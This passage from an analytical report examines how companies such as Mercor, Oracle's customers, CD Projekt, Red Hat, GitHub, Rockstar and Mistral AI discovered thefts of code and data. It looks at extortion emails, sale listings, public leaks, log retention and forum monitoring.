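The claimed size varied between reports. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, about 4 terabytes in all. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) reports that Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have hundreds of gigabytes. The samples on the leak site included what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two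 videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, but did not answer journalists' questions about what Lapsus$ said it had stolen. In June, after its investigation, Mercor confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that, according to Mercor, the intruder reached sensitive information on only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Mercor also said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers worked on their own platforms. It has not confirmed the theft of 4 terabytes of data or of its source code.

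Mercor says it quickly detected and blocked the intruder. It probably had some warning before the sale post, since LiteLLM's developers had stopped releasing new versions by 25 March because of the attack. But thousands of companies may have installed the malicious code, and none of them could learn from that warning alone whether its files had been copied. Without a date for Mercor's discovery, it is impossible to say whether the company or Lapsus$ identified the theft first.

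### What Mercor's customers did

It is also unclear how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta first heard. Mercor says it kept in regular contact with customers during the investigation and gave each one the findings relevant to it, but has not published when it first warned them. Any of the three could have read about the Lapsus$ claim in the press by 31 March.

Within days, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article cites Wired's reporting that the thieves may have taken details of how the companies train their models, though nobody has publicly confirmed that they did.

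OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running. Benzinga, relaying Wired, reports that OpenAI ruled out any effect on its users' data but was still reviewing whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets. OpenAI could probably rule out an effect on users from its own records, which would show whether it had ever given Mercor their data. But it needed Mercor's logs and investigation results to learn whether anyone had copied the datasets Mercor held.

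Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor, citing its security review. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor still sought a valuation of $20 billion that July, twice its earlier one.

### Why the thief may tell the owner first

A supplier has reason to delay telling customers about a theft, or to tell them very little, because it could lose their business. Okta and Meta each dropped the supplier involved. A supplier may also not know what it has lost, and a hasty warning could alarm customers whose files are safe, as Okta's figure of 366 shows.

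A thief doesn't have these reasons to wait. The owner of a design may well value its secrecy more than the manufacturer does, so the thief can demand money from the owner too. REvil needed only a few drawings and a public website to approach Apple.

But REvil turned to Apple only after Quanta refused to pay. If Quanta had paid quickly, the group would have had less reason to involve Apple, and Apple might have depended entirely on Quanta to tell it about the theft. Owners are therefore most likely to hear from the thief when the supplier refuses to pay, and they could miss thefts that suppliers settle privately.

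A contract can require the supplier to report an incident, but only if the owner asked for this beforehand. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations did not always include outside contractors in their security risk planning. It recommended writing security requirements into contracts and holding contractors to standards similar to the company's own. The Okta case suggests two more specific terms: a deadline for sharing findings during an investigation, and a right to see the underlying logs.

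Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. An owner that learns of a theft after 60 days, as Okta's customers did with the Sitel intrusion, would have only a month left to save the earliest records.

### Training on rented computers

An AI company that trains models on rented computers keeps its weights and training code on another company's hardware. It is better placed than Apple was with Quanta, because cloud providers give customers many of the records of what happens in their accounts. The customer and the provider usually divide the records as follows, though this varies by provider and contract.

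| Record | Who usually holds it | What it could reveal about a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log of the cloud account | The provider creates it and the customer can read it | Which user or key listed files, started machines or changed permissions |
| Log of reads of individual stored files | The customer, often only if it has switched the log on | Which key read the weights or code, and when |
| Network traffic records for the account | The customer, often only if it has switched them on | How much data left, and for which address |
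| Logs from programs on the rented machines | The customer | Which user or program opened the files |
| Logs of the underlying hardware and the software that divides it among customers | The provider | Whether someone copied data from outside the customer's own system |
| Logins by the provider's staff and internal systems | The provider, which may share some of them | Whether someone used the provider's own access to reach the files |
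| Building access and disk disposal records | The provider | Whether someone could have physically removed the data |

The customer's share of these records is most useful when a thief uses the customer's own keys. Hartman describes how TeamPCP did this after the LiteLLM attack, based on an investigation by the cloud security company Wiz. The group ran a program to check which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours, the group was listing the permissions, machines, databases and stored files in the accounts those keys opened. Hartman advises companies to search their cloud audit logs for such listings by unfamiliar users, and for conspicuous names such as "massive-exfil", which the group gave to some of the things it created. A customer that checked its logs daily might catch this before the thief had copied much. It would be harder to spot a thief who used a training job's key and read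 only the files that job usually reads.

If a thief gets in through the provider, the customer's logs may contain no trace of the theft. A lawsuit against Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, describes a possible example. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), the complaint says that on 6 October 2026 Fireworks reported that it had found unauthorised use of its internal credentials. Someone had accessed secret keys and tokens belonging to some customer accounts. The plaintiff, a former Uber driver, alleges that an intruder also accessed images of drivers' licences. These are allegations, and they do not concern stolen weights.

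In an intrusion like the one alleged, the provider's records would show the misuse of internal credentials. The customer might see something only later, if the thief used a stolen key on one of the customer's other systems, and the log would then show the use of a valid key. The customer would need a warning from the provider to know that the key had been stolen, and the provider's logs to learn whether the thief had already copied the weights.

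## Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025: extortion emails before the flaw was known

On 29 September 2025, executives at many large organisations began receiving extortion emails from a group calling itself Cl0p, or Clop. The group claimed to have broken into the recipients' Oracle E-Business Suite and copied their documents. According to CyberScoop's *Washington Post confirms data on nearly 10,000 people stolen*, Oracle, its customers and outside researchers did not know of the attacks until then. In the Nvidia, Quanta and Okta cases, by contrast, somebody on the victims' side probably had an earlier warning.

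### What the software does and what the flaw allowed

Companies use E-Business Suite to run finance, supply chains and customer relations, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Apps Exploited by Hackers in New Extortion Campaign* (2025). They often use it for staff records and payments too. Technology companies normally keep source code and chip designs elsewhere, so the case is better evidence of how companies discover a theft than of what happens to stolen technology.

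Oracle warned that the flaw, CVE-2025-61882, let an attacker who could reach the software over a network run programs on the server without a username or password. Oracle rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were using it before Oracle had a patch.

*Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the August attacks worked. The suite uses templates to lay out documents. The attackers got past the login, saved a template containing malicious code in the suite's database, and requested a preview of it, which ran the code.

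### From the first attempts to the patch

Ukhanov and colleagues at Google and Mandiant traced suspicious traffic back to 10 July. They could not confirm that it was an attack, but it came from an internet address that the attackers used in August. Two victims, The Washington Post and the software company GlobalLogic, also date their breaches to 10 July.

Oracle released a routine set of patches later that month. Some later attempts to break in may have failed, which suggests the patches had closed one way in. An attacker was using a different one by 9 August. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, also dates the first known exploitation to 9 August.

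The group sent its September emails from hundreds or perhaps thousands of hijacked accounts at unrelated organisations, a common way to get past spam filters. The emails included no price, so victims had to reply to learn it. Halcyon, a security company helping victims, said one demand was as high as $50 million.

Executives had few ways to check the emails' claims. The contact addresses had been on Cl0p's leak site since at least May, which linked the sender to the brand but did not prove a theft. On 2 October Oracle's chief security officer said the attackers had potentially used flaws fixed in the July patches, according to The Record's *Oracle links extortion campaign to bugs addressed in July patch*. A customer that had installed those patches could reasonably have taken the email for a bluff until Oracle disclosed the new flaw on 4 October.

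| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Suspicious traffic reached E-Business Suite servers |
| 9 August | First known exploitation of the zero-day |
| 22 August | The intruder's access to The Washington Post's system ended |
| 29 September | The extortion emails began |
| 2 October | Oracle pointed to flaws it had patched in July |
| 3 October | Someone posted code for attacking the suite on Telegram |
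| 4 October | Oracle disclosed CVE-2025-61882 and issued an emergency patch |
| 11 October | Oracle patched a further flaw, CVE-2025-61884 |
| Early November | Cl0p's leak site named Logitech |
| About 20 November | The leak site named Broadcom and other large companies |

The emails began 51 days after the first known exploitation and 81 days after the suspicious traffic of 10 July. Each victim's wait depended on when the thieves reached it. The Washington Post heard from the group 38 days after the intruder's access to its system had ended. The newspaper took another 28 days to establish the extent of the theft, which involved the records of 9,720 people and included bank details and Social Security numbers. By comparison, when attackers revealed themselves in Mandiant's 2025 cases, they had typically been inside the victim's systems for a week.

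GlobalLogic's account of the breach begins with Oracle's announcement of 4 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GlobalLogic Becomes Latest Cl0p Victim After Oracle EBS Attack*. The company's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* dates the discovery to 9 October, 91 days after the breach. Oracle had been investigating because its customers were receiving extortion emails. Cl0p's emails therefore also alerted, through Oracle, companies that had not received any or had ignored them.

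### Why the victims' monitoring missed it

Security software often looks for files or techniques that its makers have seen before. Nobody had described this flaw, and the attackers left few files to find. Their first piece of code was stored in the suite's database among the legitimate templates. It loaded further programs into the server's memory without saving them to disk, where a virus scanner normally looks.

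The attackers also disguised their communications. One of their programs, GOLDVEIN.JAVA, contacted their server with a message that imitated the start of an ordinary encrypted connection. It sent back its results inside web page comments, which browsers do not display. CrowdStrike saw outbound connections on the network port that secure websites use. Mandiant encountered GOLDVEIN.JAVA more often than any other malicious program in 2025, though in only 3.2% of its investigations.

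The server the attackers broke into gave them access to the documents they wanted, so they had less need to move through the rest of the network, which often exposes intruders. They also encrypted nothing, so the victims' systems kept working.

The attack left some traces, including templates with telltale names in customers' databases. Ukhanov and colleagues advised customers to search for these templates and to block unnecessary connections from the server to the internet. Blocking connections could have hindered the theft even before the flaw was known, because the attackers' programs had to contact an outside server. The carmaker Mazda, which Cl0p listed as a victim, may have stopped an attack in a similar way. It told SecurityWeek that it had found traces of an attack but that its defences had prevented any leak (*Mazda Says No Data Leakage or Operational Impact From Oracle Hack*).

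### Why many could not tell what had gone

Victims generally could not reconstruct what the thieves had copied, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*. Many victims of Cl0p's earlier campaign against the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023 had done so.

The difficulty came partly from the attackers' use of programs that existed only in memory, which an administrator could have erased by restarting a server in response to the emails. When Ukhanov and colleagues published their analysis, Mandiant had not recovered any of the programs that GOLDVEIN.JAVA downloaded, so even professional investigators had an incomplete view of what the intruders did.

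Because of the delay, a company that kept its logs for the common period of 90 days had only nine days after the first emails to save its 10 July records. If it waited until GlobalLogic's discovery date, it missed that deadline by a day.

Dissent (2025) reported in *Update on the emerging CL0P extortion campaign targeting Oracle E-Business Suite* that the thieves had given victims genuine lists of stolen files during negotiations. In some cases there was evidence that they had taken terabytes of data. Such a list can show a victim that a theft happened and where to start looking, but the thief can leave files out.

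### Why the group waits

Cl0p's associates had used the same method several times before, finding an unknown flaw in a product that stores many companies' files, stealing from as many customers as they could, and sending demands weeks later. Coveware counts the Oracle campaign as the fifth of this kind since 2021. Mandiant attributes the Oracle campaign to a suspected branch of FIN11, a criminal group behind many of the earlier campaigns.

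The group waits to send its demands because the first message alerts every other target. Oracle issued an emergency patch five days after the emails began. If the group had contacted its first victim in mid-August, Oracle might have patched the flaw that month, and other customers could have installed the patch before the group reached them. Ukhanov and colleagues conclude that delaying the demands almost certainly increases the total damage, because the thieves can rob many organisations before anyone raises an alarm.

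Attackers who stay quiet also keep rivals from exploiting the same flaw. Once the campaign was public, someone in a Telegram channel posted code for attacking the suite and criticised Cl0p's tactics. CrowdStrike expected the posted code and Oracle's patch to encourage other criminals to attack customers that had not yet updated.

Waiting before sending demands is risky for the thief, because a single alert customer could discover the intrusion and expose the flaw. The hidden programs and small network footprint reduced that risk. With this kind of thief, the wait depends less on the value of one company's files than on how long the thief needs to finish stealing from the others, so an early victim can expect the longest wait.

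There was a second delay between the emails and the public naming of victims. The group had named no victims from the campaign on its leak site by 9 October, and it named several of the largest only around 20 November. A supplier or customer that relied on the site would have learned of those thefts more than three months after the attacks in early August.

Something similar happened in June 2026 with PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for payroll and staff records. Oracle warned customers of a serious flaw a day after a criminal group said it had used the flaw in a large campaign, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad's *Oracle warns of a security flaw hackers exploited to breach more than 100 companies* (2026).

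### What the technology companies confirmed

By March 2026 Cl0p had listed more than 100 alleged victims, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle EBS Hack*. Technology companies on the list gave very different accounts.

GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, confirmed that the theft had compromised the data of 10,471 current and former employees.

Logitech (2025), which makes computer accessories, said on 14 November that an intruder had exploited a zero-day in another company's software and copied data from Logitech's internal system. It believed the data included limited information about employees and consumers, and data on customers and suppliers. It reported no effect on its products or manufacturing. Logitech did not name Oracle or say when it had detected the theft, but Cl0p had already listed it as a victim of the Oracle campaign. According to SecurityWeek, the group leaked 1.8 terabytes of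 archives that it said came from Logitech.

SecurityWeek's *Canon Says Subsidiary Impacted by Oracle EBS Hack* reported that Canon confirmed an attack but said it had affected only a web server at a subsidiary of its American business.

Broadcom, which makes chips and software, had said nothing publicly by mid-March 2026, although Cl0p had released more than 2 terabytes of files under Broadcom's name. SecurityWeek examined the file listings for some of the larger companies and concluded, without downloading the files, that they came from E-Business Suite. This supports Cl0p's account of where it got the files but gives little indication of how sensitive they are.

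None of the companies' accounts mentions stolen source code or product designs, but a company that lost only commercial documents might have no legal duty to announce it. Silence also doesn't reliably show whether a theft happened. The cosmetics company Estée Lauder, like Broadcom, was still silent in March. In July it disclosed a breach dating from 9 August 2025, which it had identified only in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Estée Lauder customer data compromised in Oracle E-Business Suite breach* (2026). Cl0p had listed the company seven months before June, so the June date may refer to when Estée Lauder established whose data was involved, not when it first suspected a theft.

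### The Salesforce thefts: a separate extortionist?

The delay between theft and demand can also be long when one group steals the files and another makes the demand. That may have happened with the thefts by phone call that preceded the ShinyHunters extortion notes of 2025. The victims were customers of Salesforce, which sells cloud software for storing customer records.

Because of the long delay, Mandiant tracks the thieves and the extortionists separately, as UNC6040 and UNC6240. These labels are provisional, and the same people may have done both. If they were different people, a victim might have heard about the theft only because the thieves found a partner, and the partner might not have known exactly how the thieves got in.

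The Salesforce victims had a better chance than the Oracle victims of finding the theft themselves. Connecting an application to a cloud account normally leaves a record that an administrator can review, and an unfamiliar application with access to every customer record is a reason to investigate. The Oracle victims would have had to search a database for templates before anyone had told them which ones were suspicious.

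### Few victims replied or paid

Coveware, which sells incident response services, including negotiation with extortionists, thought the Oracle campaign was close to ideal for extortion because the data was often commercially sensitive and victims could not tell what had been taken. Yet Coveware saw some of the lowest levels of engagement and payment of any Cl0p campaign.

Coveware gives no payment rate for the Oracle victims. For earlier campaigns against file-transfer products, it estimates that close to 25% of victims paid after the Accellion thefts in 2021, close to 20% after GoAnywhere in 2023 and about 2.5% after MOVEit later that year. It recorded no payments after the Cleo campaign in 2024.

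Its explanation is that companies have learned how little they gain by paying when the thief has only copied their data. Companies that pay must still notify regulators and the people affected, and they are about as likely to be sued as those that don't. The thief can keep the files, leak some of them or demand money again months later. Even replying can be dangerous, since some extortionists harass executives or make false emergency calls that send armed police to their homes.

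Coveware's figures come only from cases it handled, and when it praises victims who took expert advice, it is also promoting its own services. But a company that sells negotiation has little to gain from reporting that few victims want to negotiate. Its clients may also be more inclined to pay than companies that deleted the email. Cl0p's leak site is consistent with Coveware's finding, since the group published files for most of the victims it listed, though victims that paid quickly may never have been listed.

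A company that refuses to reply to the extortion email gives up the chance to see the group's list of stolen files. If it cannot reconstruct the theft itself, it may learn what it lost only when the group publishes the files.

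## Source code held for ransom or put up for sale: CD Projekt, Red Hat, GitHub and Rockstar

The thieves in the Oracle campaign mostly took business documents and wrote to the victims to get them to pay. Stolen source code may also interest people other than the victim. Criminals can search it for passwords and flaws, and an unfinished game will attract fans' attention. Thieves demanded a ransom from CD Projekt in 2021 and, by their own account, tried to demand one from Red Hat in 2025. In 2026, the thieves who stole from GitHub advertised for a buyer, and an anonymous leaker published Rockstar's next game clip by clip while promoting a cryptocurrency.

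### CD Projekt: a note on the encrypted systems

CD Projekt is the Polish studio behind *Cyberpunk 2077* and the *Witcher* games. On 8 February 2021 it discovered that an intruder had broken into its network, copied data, encrypted some systems and left a ransom note, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyberpunk 2077 developer refuses to pay up after ransomware attack*.

In the note, which IBTimes quotes, the thieves claimed to have full copies of the source code for *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3*, the card game *Gwent* and an unreleased version of *The Witcher 3*. They threatened to sell or leak the code and send company documents to their "contacts in gaming journalism" unless the studio contacted them within 48 hours. They also said they had copied the code from the studio's Perforce server, which stores source code and its history. That claim gave the company a specific server whose logs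 it could check first.

CD Projekt published the ransom note the next day (Meyer, 2021, *Cyberpunk 2077 maker refuses to play ransomware attacker's game*). It refused to pay or negotiate, although it knew the thieves might release the data (*CD Projekt Red hacked, refuses to pay ransom, opts for transparency*). By publishing the note, the studio stopped the thieves from choosing when investors and players heard about the attack. Its share price still fell 6% on the news.

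CD Projekt's statement mentions no warning before 8 February. The encryption would have revealed the intrusion even without a note, but the note was probably the first sign of theft, and it gave the first account of its extent. At first, the company acknowledged that the intruder had "collected certain data" but not that this included source code, as Lilly (2021) pointed out in *Cyberpunk 2077 And Witcher 3 Source Code Pwned*.

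Within days, researchers who watch criminal forums reported that someone was auctioning the code. The sellers then closed the auction, saying they had accepted an offer made outside the forum. Nobody has confirmed a sale, and any buyer probably did not have exclusive possession of the code for long, because in June 2021 CD Projekt said it had reason to believe the stolen data was circulating online. The company could not yet confirm exactly what the data contained.

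### Red Hat: a demand that may have reached the wrong desk

Red Hat sells business versions of Linux and other open-source software. Their code is largely public, so a thief gains little by stealing it. In 2025, a group called the Crimson Collective stole files from the company's consulting business instead.

The group announced the theft on Telegram on 1 October 2025. It claimed to have about 570 gigabytes of compressed data from some 28,000 repositories, according to Daily Security Review's *Red Hat Data Breach Escalates as ShinyHunters Joins Extortion*. 404 Media's *Red Hat Investigating Breach Impacting as Many as 28,000 Customers* gives 28,000 as the number of customers, which looks like a misreading. The repositories were on a server running GitLab, a program teams use to store code and work on it together.

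The files included customer engagement reports, which consultants write about their work on a client's systems. Such a report can help an intruder break into the client's network, and the Crimson Collective claimed it had already got into some customers' systems. The names on its list of stolen reports included Bank of America, Boeing, Samsung and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers claim to have plundered Red Hat's GitLab repos*.

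Red Hat first said it was "aware of reports" of an incident. It later said it had "recently detected" unauthorised access to the server, and had then removed the intruder, isolated the server and contacted the authorities. Its investigation had found that the intruder copied some data. Expert Insights' *Red Hat Confirms Breach Of GitLab Instance* (2025) quotes the later statement, which does not give a date of detection.

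The thieves said they broke in around the middle of September, according to the security company Anomali. That would have given Red Hat about two weeks to find them before the Telegram post on 1 October. Red Hat said it removed the intruder, which suggests that the intruder still had access when the company noticed. Red Hat could have noticed before 1 October, or only that day, after someone there read the post.

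The Crimson Collective said it tried to contact Red Hat with a ransom demand before going public, and received only an automatic reply from the information security team telling it to submit a vulnerability report. The thieves are the only source for this, and they had an interest in making Red Hat look careless. But the story is plausible, because large software companies handle email from strangers in a similar way.

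### How a company can miss a real demand

Many software companies publish a contact address, often in a file called security.txt on their website, so that outsiders can report flaws in their products. An extortionist looking for a company's security staff may well find that address first.

Staff who handle vulnerability reports expect a product name and instructions for reproducing the flaw. An extortion email contains neither, so the sender gets an automatic request for them, and the email waits among hundreds of speculative or worthless reports until somebody closes it. The people who defend the company's own network may never see it. Emails to executives can also fail because a spam filter stops them or the executives ignore them, as happened in one case the Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed.

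A well-meaning warning can get lost in the same way, as happened at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) describes how a CISA contractor left passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such secrets, sent nine automated alerts and got no answer. According to CISA, a researcher then emailed the contractor and tried the agency's vulnerability-reporting platform, which is meant for flaws that affect other organisations, before going to a reporter. CISA acknowledged the reporter's message quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel many of the exposed keys.

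Guillaume Valadon, a GitGuardian researcher, says CISA ignored the nine alerts. But GitGuardian sends its automated alerts to the account that exposed the secrets, so they may have reached only the contractor, and nobody at CISA who could have acted on them.

CISA concluded that an organisation needs a clearly marked channel for reports about its own systems, separate from the one for its products. Valadon adds that it should publish the reporting instructions in several prominent places. These recommendations were written for helpful researchers, but extortionists can use the same channel. A company could also have a person read every message from someone who claims to have its files, and pass any samples directly to the staff who investigate intrusions. It could test this process by sending a mock demand to each published address.

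A thief who wants money has good reason to try again, so a lost demand is more likely to delay news of the theft than to suppress it. If the Crimson Collective's dates are right, the delay at Red Hat was two weeks at most. Even so, Red Hat's customers could have used that time to change any passwords that appeared in the stolen reports.

The public announcement led a second extortionist to join the campaign. ShinyHunters, the name on the Salesforce extortion notes, published samples of the customer reports and set a deadline of 10 October.

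### GitHub: detected on Monday, advertised by Tuesday

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores code for more than 150 million developers. In May 2026 TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

The thieves got in through Nx Console, a third-party extension for Visual Studio Code, the code editor a GitHub employee was using. Someone had hacked an Nx developer's computer and released a poisoned version of the extension. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* traces that hack to a supply-chain attack on TanStack, a set of free programming tools. The TanStack attack also affected OpenAI and Mistral AI.

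The extension collected access tokens, which let a program log in without a password, from the GitHub employee's machine. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026), the thieves used the stolen credentials to clone the repositories, or download complete copies. Developers clone repositories every day with the same kind of credentials, so a single download would not look suspicious, but thousands from one account might. Sophos advises companies to search their logs for mass cloning.

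| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 18 May | The poisoned version of Nx Console appeared. GitHub detected and contained the compromise of the employee's machine and began replacing its most important passwords and keys |
| Tuesday 19 May | TeamPCP's sale listing attracted public attention, and GitHub announced an investigation |
| Wednesday 20 May, 04:04 UTC | GitHub gave details of the intrusion on X |
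| Wednesday 20 May | GitHub published a fuller statement on its blog |

GitHub's own statements support 18 May as the date it detected the unauthorized access, although Sophos gives 19 May. Wales (2026), GitHub's chief information security officer, wrote in *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* that the detection happened on Monday 18 May. GitHub (2026) also said "yesterday" in posts on X, which it published while it was still Tuesday evening in the United States.

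The time of the listing is less certain. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that researchers were already tracking the sale when GitHub announced its investigation, and mentions an account that follows criminal forums in connection with the hours just before the announcement. The listing can't have been much older than that, because the poisoned extension appeared only on 18 May and the thieves had to copy the repositories before offering them.

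GitHub therefore almost certainly detected the intrusion before outsiders noticed the listing, and probably before TeamPCP posted it. An account linked to the group gave some support for this when it complained on X that "GitHub knew for hours" and had delayed telling the public. The complaint implies that GitHub did not need the public announcement to learn of the attack.

It is less certain whether GitHub had found the theft by then. It began replacing keys on Monday, but a company would do that after any break-in to a developer's machine, even if it didn't know files were missing. The thieves' listing claimed about 3,800 repositories, which gave GitHub's investigators a number to check against their logs. In its first public estimate of the theft's extent, GitHub called that claim "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far.

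### "This is not a ransom"

TeamPCP asked for at least $50,000. It promised to sell to one buyer and then destroy its own copy, but said it would publish everything for free if nobody bought it. The Hacker News quotes the group as saying that this was "not a ransom" and that it did not care about extorting GitHub. Lapsus$ then joined TeamPCP in a second offer, at $95,000, that repeated the disclaimer and the threat to publish.

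The threat put pressure on GitHub, whatever the sellers called it. GitHub could have bought the files to stop them from spreading, although it would have had to trust the thieves to delete their copies. Unlike a ransom demand, the offer did not require GitHub to reply or even know about it, because TeamPCP could sell to anyone with $50,000.

The price was low for the internal code of such a widely used service. Rakesh Krishnan, a security researcher, said the files related to GitHub's AI coding assistant Copilot, CodeQL tools, internal infrastructure and security tools, among other things. A buyer could search them for working keys or unfixed flaws. GitHub had been replacing its most powerful keys since Monday, which reduced what the files were worth, but a flaw would stay valuable until GitHub found and fixed it.

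Sellers of source code therefore have a reason to hide the theft from the victim. A thief who approaches buyers privately can offer keys that still work. Advertising reaches more buyers but may alert the company. TeamPCP had less to lose from advertising because GitHub had already found the compromised machine. If GitHub had noticed nothing, a careful seller might have sold the code privately.

### Rockstar: a leak paid for by its audience

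Clips of *Grand Theft Auto VI* began circulating under the name CyberLeek on about 18 August 2026, three months before Rockstar Games' planned release of the game. *Rockstar Finally Releases A Statement On The GTA 6 Leaks* (Walker, 2026) reports that there were 15 clips by 26 August. They came out just before Rockstar's own presentation of the game on Netflix.

CyberLeek published a manifesto, which Ardetto (2026) summarises in *The GTA 6 Leak Situation Explained*. CyberLeek demanded that publishers across the industry stop selling digital pre-orders, stop charging for extra single-player content already in a game's files, and let people play single-player games offline after the servers shut down. CyberLeek also objected to Rockstar's decision not to sell GTA 6 on disc. Like Lapsus$ with Nvidia, the leaker could present this as a campaign on behalf of customers.

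CyberLeek could also make money from the leaks even if Rockstar never replied. Kapko (2026) reports in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* that CyberLeek promoted a cryptocurrency token, marked the clips with links for buying it, and offered advertising space on future leaks. Fans had to donate to vote on what CyberLeek leaked next. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, pointed out that the token, the marked clips and the advertising all make more money when more people are watching.

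Nobody has publicly established where the files came from. Kapko writes that either a hacker had reached Rockstar's most sensitive systems or an insider had supplied the material. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, thought the publisher was treating the case as an insider investigation. He said the leaker might have had a build, a runnable version of the game, which an employee could carry out on an external drive. *《GTA6》泄密者身份还未确认 不会改变营销计划* (2026), from the Chinese games site 3DM, relays a Bloomberg report that Rockstar had not identified the leaker or explained how the leak happened.

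Rockstar's parent, Take-Two Interactive, took legal action well before Rockstar commented publicly. It sent copyright notices to have the clips removed, and on 20 August it sought subpoenas (court orders to hand over records) to identify account holders at Microsoft and Discord. Edwards had suspected that the leak was a marketing stunt until he saw this response. Rockstar said nothing for about a week, then confirmed that gameplay videos had leaked and called it "heartbreaking" for its staff. By the end of August, Take-Two was telling the court about the "misappropriation" of its confidential information, according to GamingBolt's *Grand Theft Auto 6 Leaks Investigation is "Rapidly Evolving", Says Take-Two*.

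None of these statements shows what Rockstar knew before 18 August. Take-Two's requests to outside companies suggest that its own records had not identified the leaker, but they don't show whether anyone had noticed an intrusion or a missing build earlier. The first clip may have been the first sign of the theft, and it was also the start of the damage. Within a week Take-Two's market value had fallen by $2.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Behind Cyberleek?* (2026), though 3DM cautions that the leak may not be the only reason for the fall.

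On 19 November, the day the game went on sale, CyberLeek claimed to have released an Xbox build dated November 2026. The main executable, which starts the game, was missing. CyberLeek promised to publish it at the end of a countdown, or sooner if the token reached a certain market value. According to VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026), screenshots appeared to show files from a development build.

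If the date on the build is right, the files were made well after the August clips. In that case, CyberLeek must have kept its access, found a new way in, or had help from someone who could get newer files. By then, Rockstar had known about the leak for three months, and Take-Two had been using subpoenas to try to find the leaker. A published file proves that a copy got out but may not show how, and until the company knows, it can't be sure the theft has stopped.

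Rockstar had faced a more ordinary extortion attempt that April, when ShinyHunters obtained some of its data and demanded a ransom, which the company did not pay. *A Hacker Who Attacked GTA 6 Dev Rockstar Games Has Been Caught* (Parreno, 2026) describes the resulting leak as far less harmful than CyberLeek's. Meanwhile, Kurtaj, whom a jury had found responsible for the 2022 theft from Rockstar, was awaiting a retrial. Shepard (2026) reported in *GTA 6 Hacker Pleads Guilty To Cybercrimes After Infamous 2022 Leak* that he pleaded guilty in November 2026, ending the case.

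### Whom the thief needs to reach

How reliably a company hears from a thief depends on who has to see the message for the thief to profit.

| What the thief does | Who has to see it | How the company could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a ransom | Someone at the company who can approve a payment | The message goes to a spam folder or the wrong team, or the reader takes it for a bluff |
| Offers the files for sale | One buyer | The offer is private, appears on a closed forum or does not name the company |
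| Publishes the files for free | As many people as possible | Nobody recognises where the files came from |

An extortionist usually repeats a demand, tries other addresses and supplies proof, because a victim who hasn't read the message cannot pay. The victim may have some time before the files spread. CD Projekt's thieves gave the company 48 hours, enough to start replacing the passwords stored in the code.

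Unlike an extortionist, a seller has no reason to get the company's attention. If the sale succeeds quickly and quietly, the first evidence of the theft may be an attack that uses the stolen code, and the company might not connect the two. A failed sale is easier to notice because the seller may advertise more widely, find a partner or carry out a threat to publish the code.

A free public release is the hardest to miss, but by the time the company learns of the theft, other people already have the files. If the leaker publishes in stages, as CyberLeek did, the company has some time to protect whatever has not yet been released.

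### Watching the forums

Companies can try to find sale listings by having someone watch the places where thieves advertise. Security firms and volunteers keep accounts on criminal forums and Telegram channels and search new posts for company names. Dark Web Informer, which publishes screenshots of such posts, circulated both offers of GitHub's code. GitHub is famous enough that strangers will spread news of a theft from it, but a little-known supplier might have to pay for the same attention.

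A search for a company's name will miss a listing if the seller leaves the name out. The company can also have its monitoring firm search for its web addresses, repository names and the code names of unreleased products. A seller who posts a list of stolen files as proof is likely to include some of these. But the company then has to trust the firm with a list of its secret projects and update that list as projects change.

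Some of the trade is hidden, because many forums admit only members whom other criminals have vouched for, and buyers and sellers can settle a deal in private messages. An observer could have seen CD Projekt's code go up for auction, but not whether anyone made the outside offer, or who. The Red Hat thieves' Telegram channel existed from 24 September, but they first publicised the theft there on 1 October, so someone who found the channel in its first week would probably have learned nothing about Red Hat.

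## Mistral AI, 2026: training code advertised on a criminal forum

TeamPCP advertised files from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, a few days before it offered GitHub's code to buyers in May 2026. The group claimed to have about 450 repositories. Some supposedly held training code, meaning the software and settings used to prepare data and to train and test a model. This is the closest public case so far to the theft of an AI developer's training code. Mistral knew about a break-in before the listing appeared, but its public statements don't make clear whether it knew that anyone had copied its repositories.

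### A worm in the software packages

The break-in was part of a supply-chain attack on 11 and 12 May. Developers build programs partly from free packages downloaded from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages. The attackers published nearly all of these versions within five hours.

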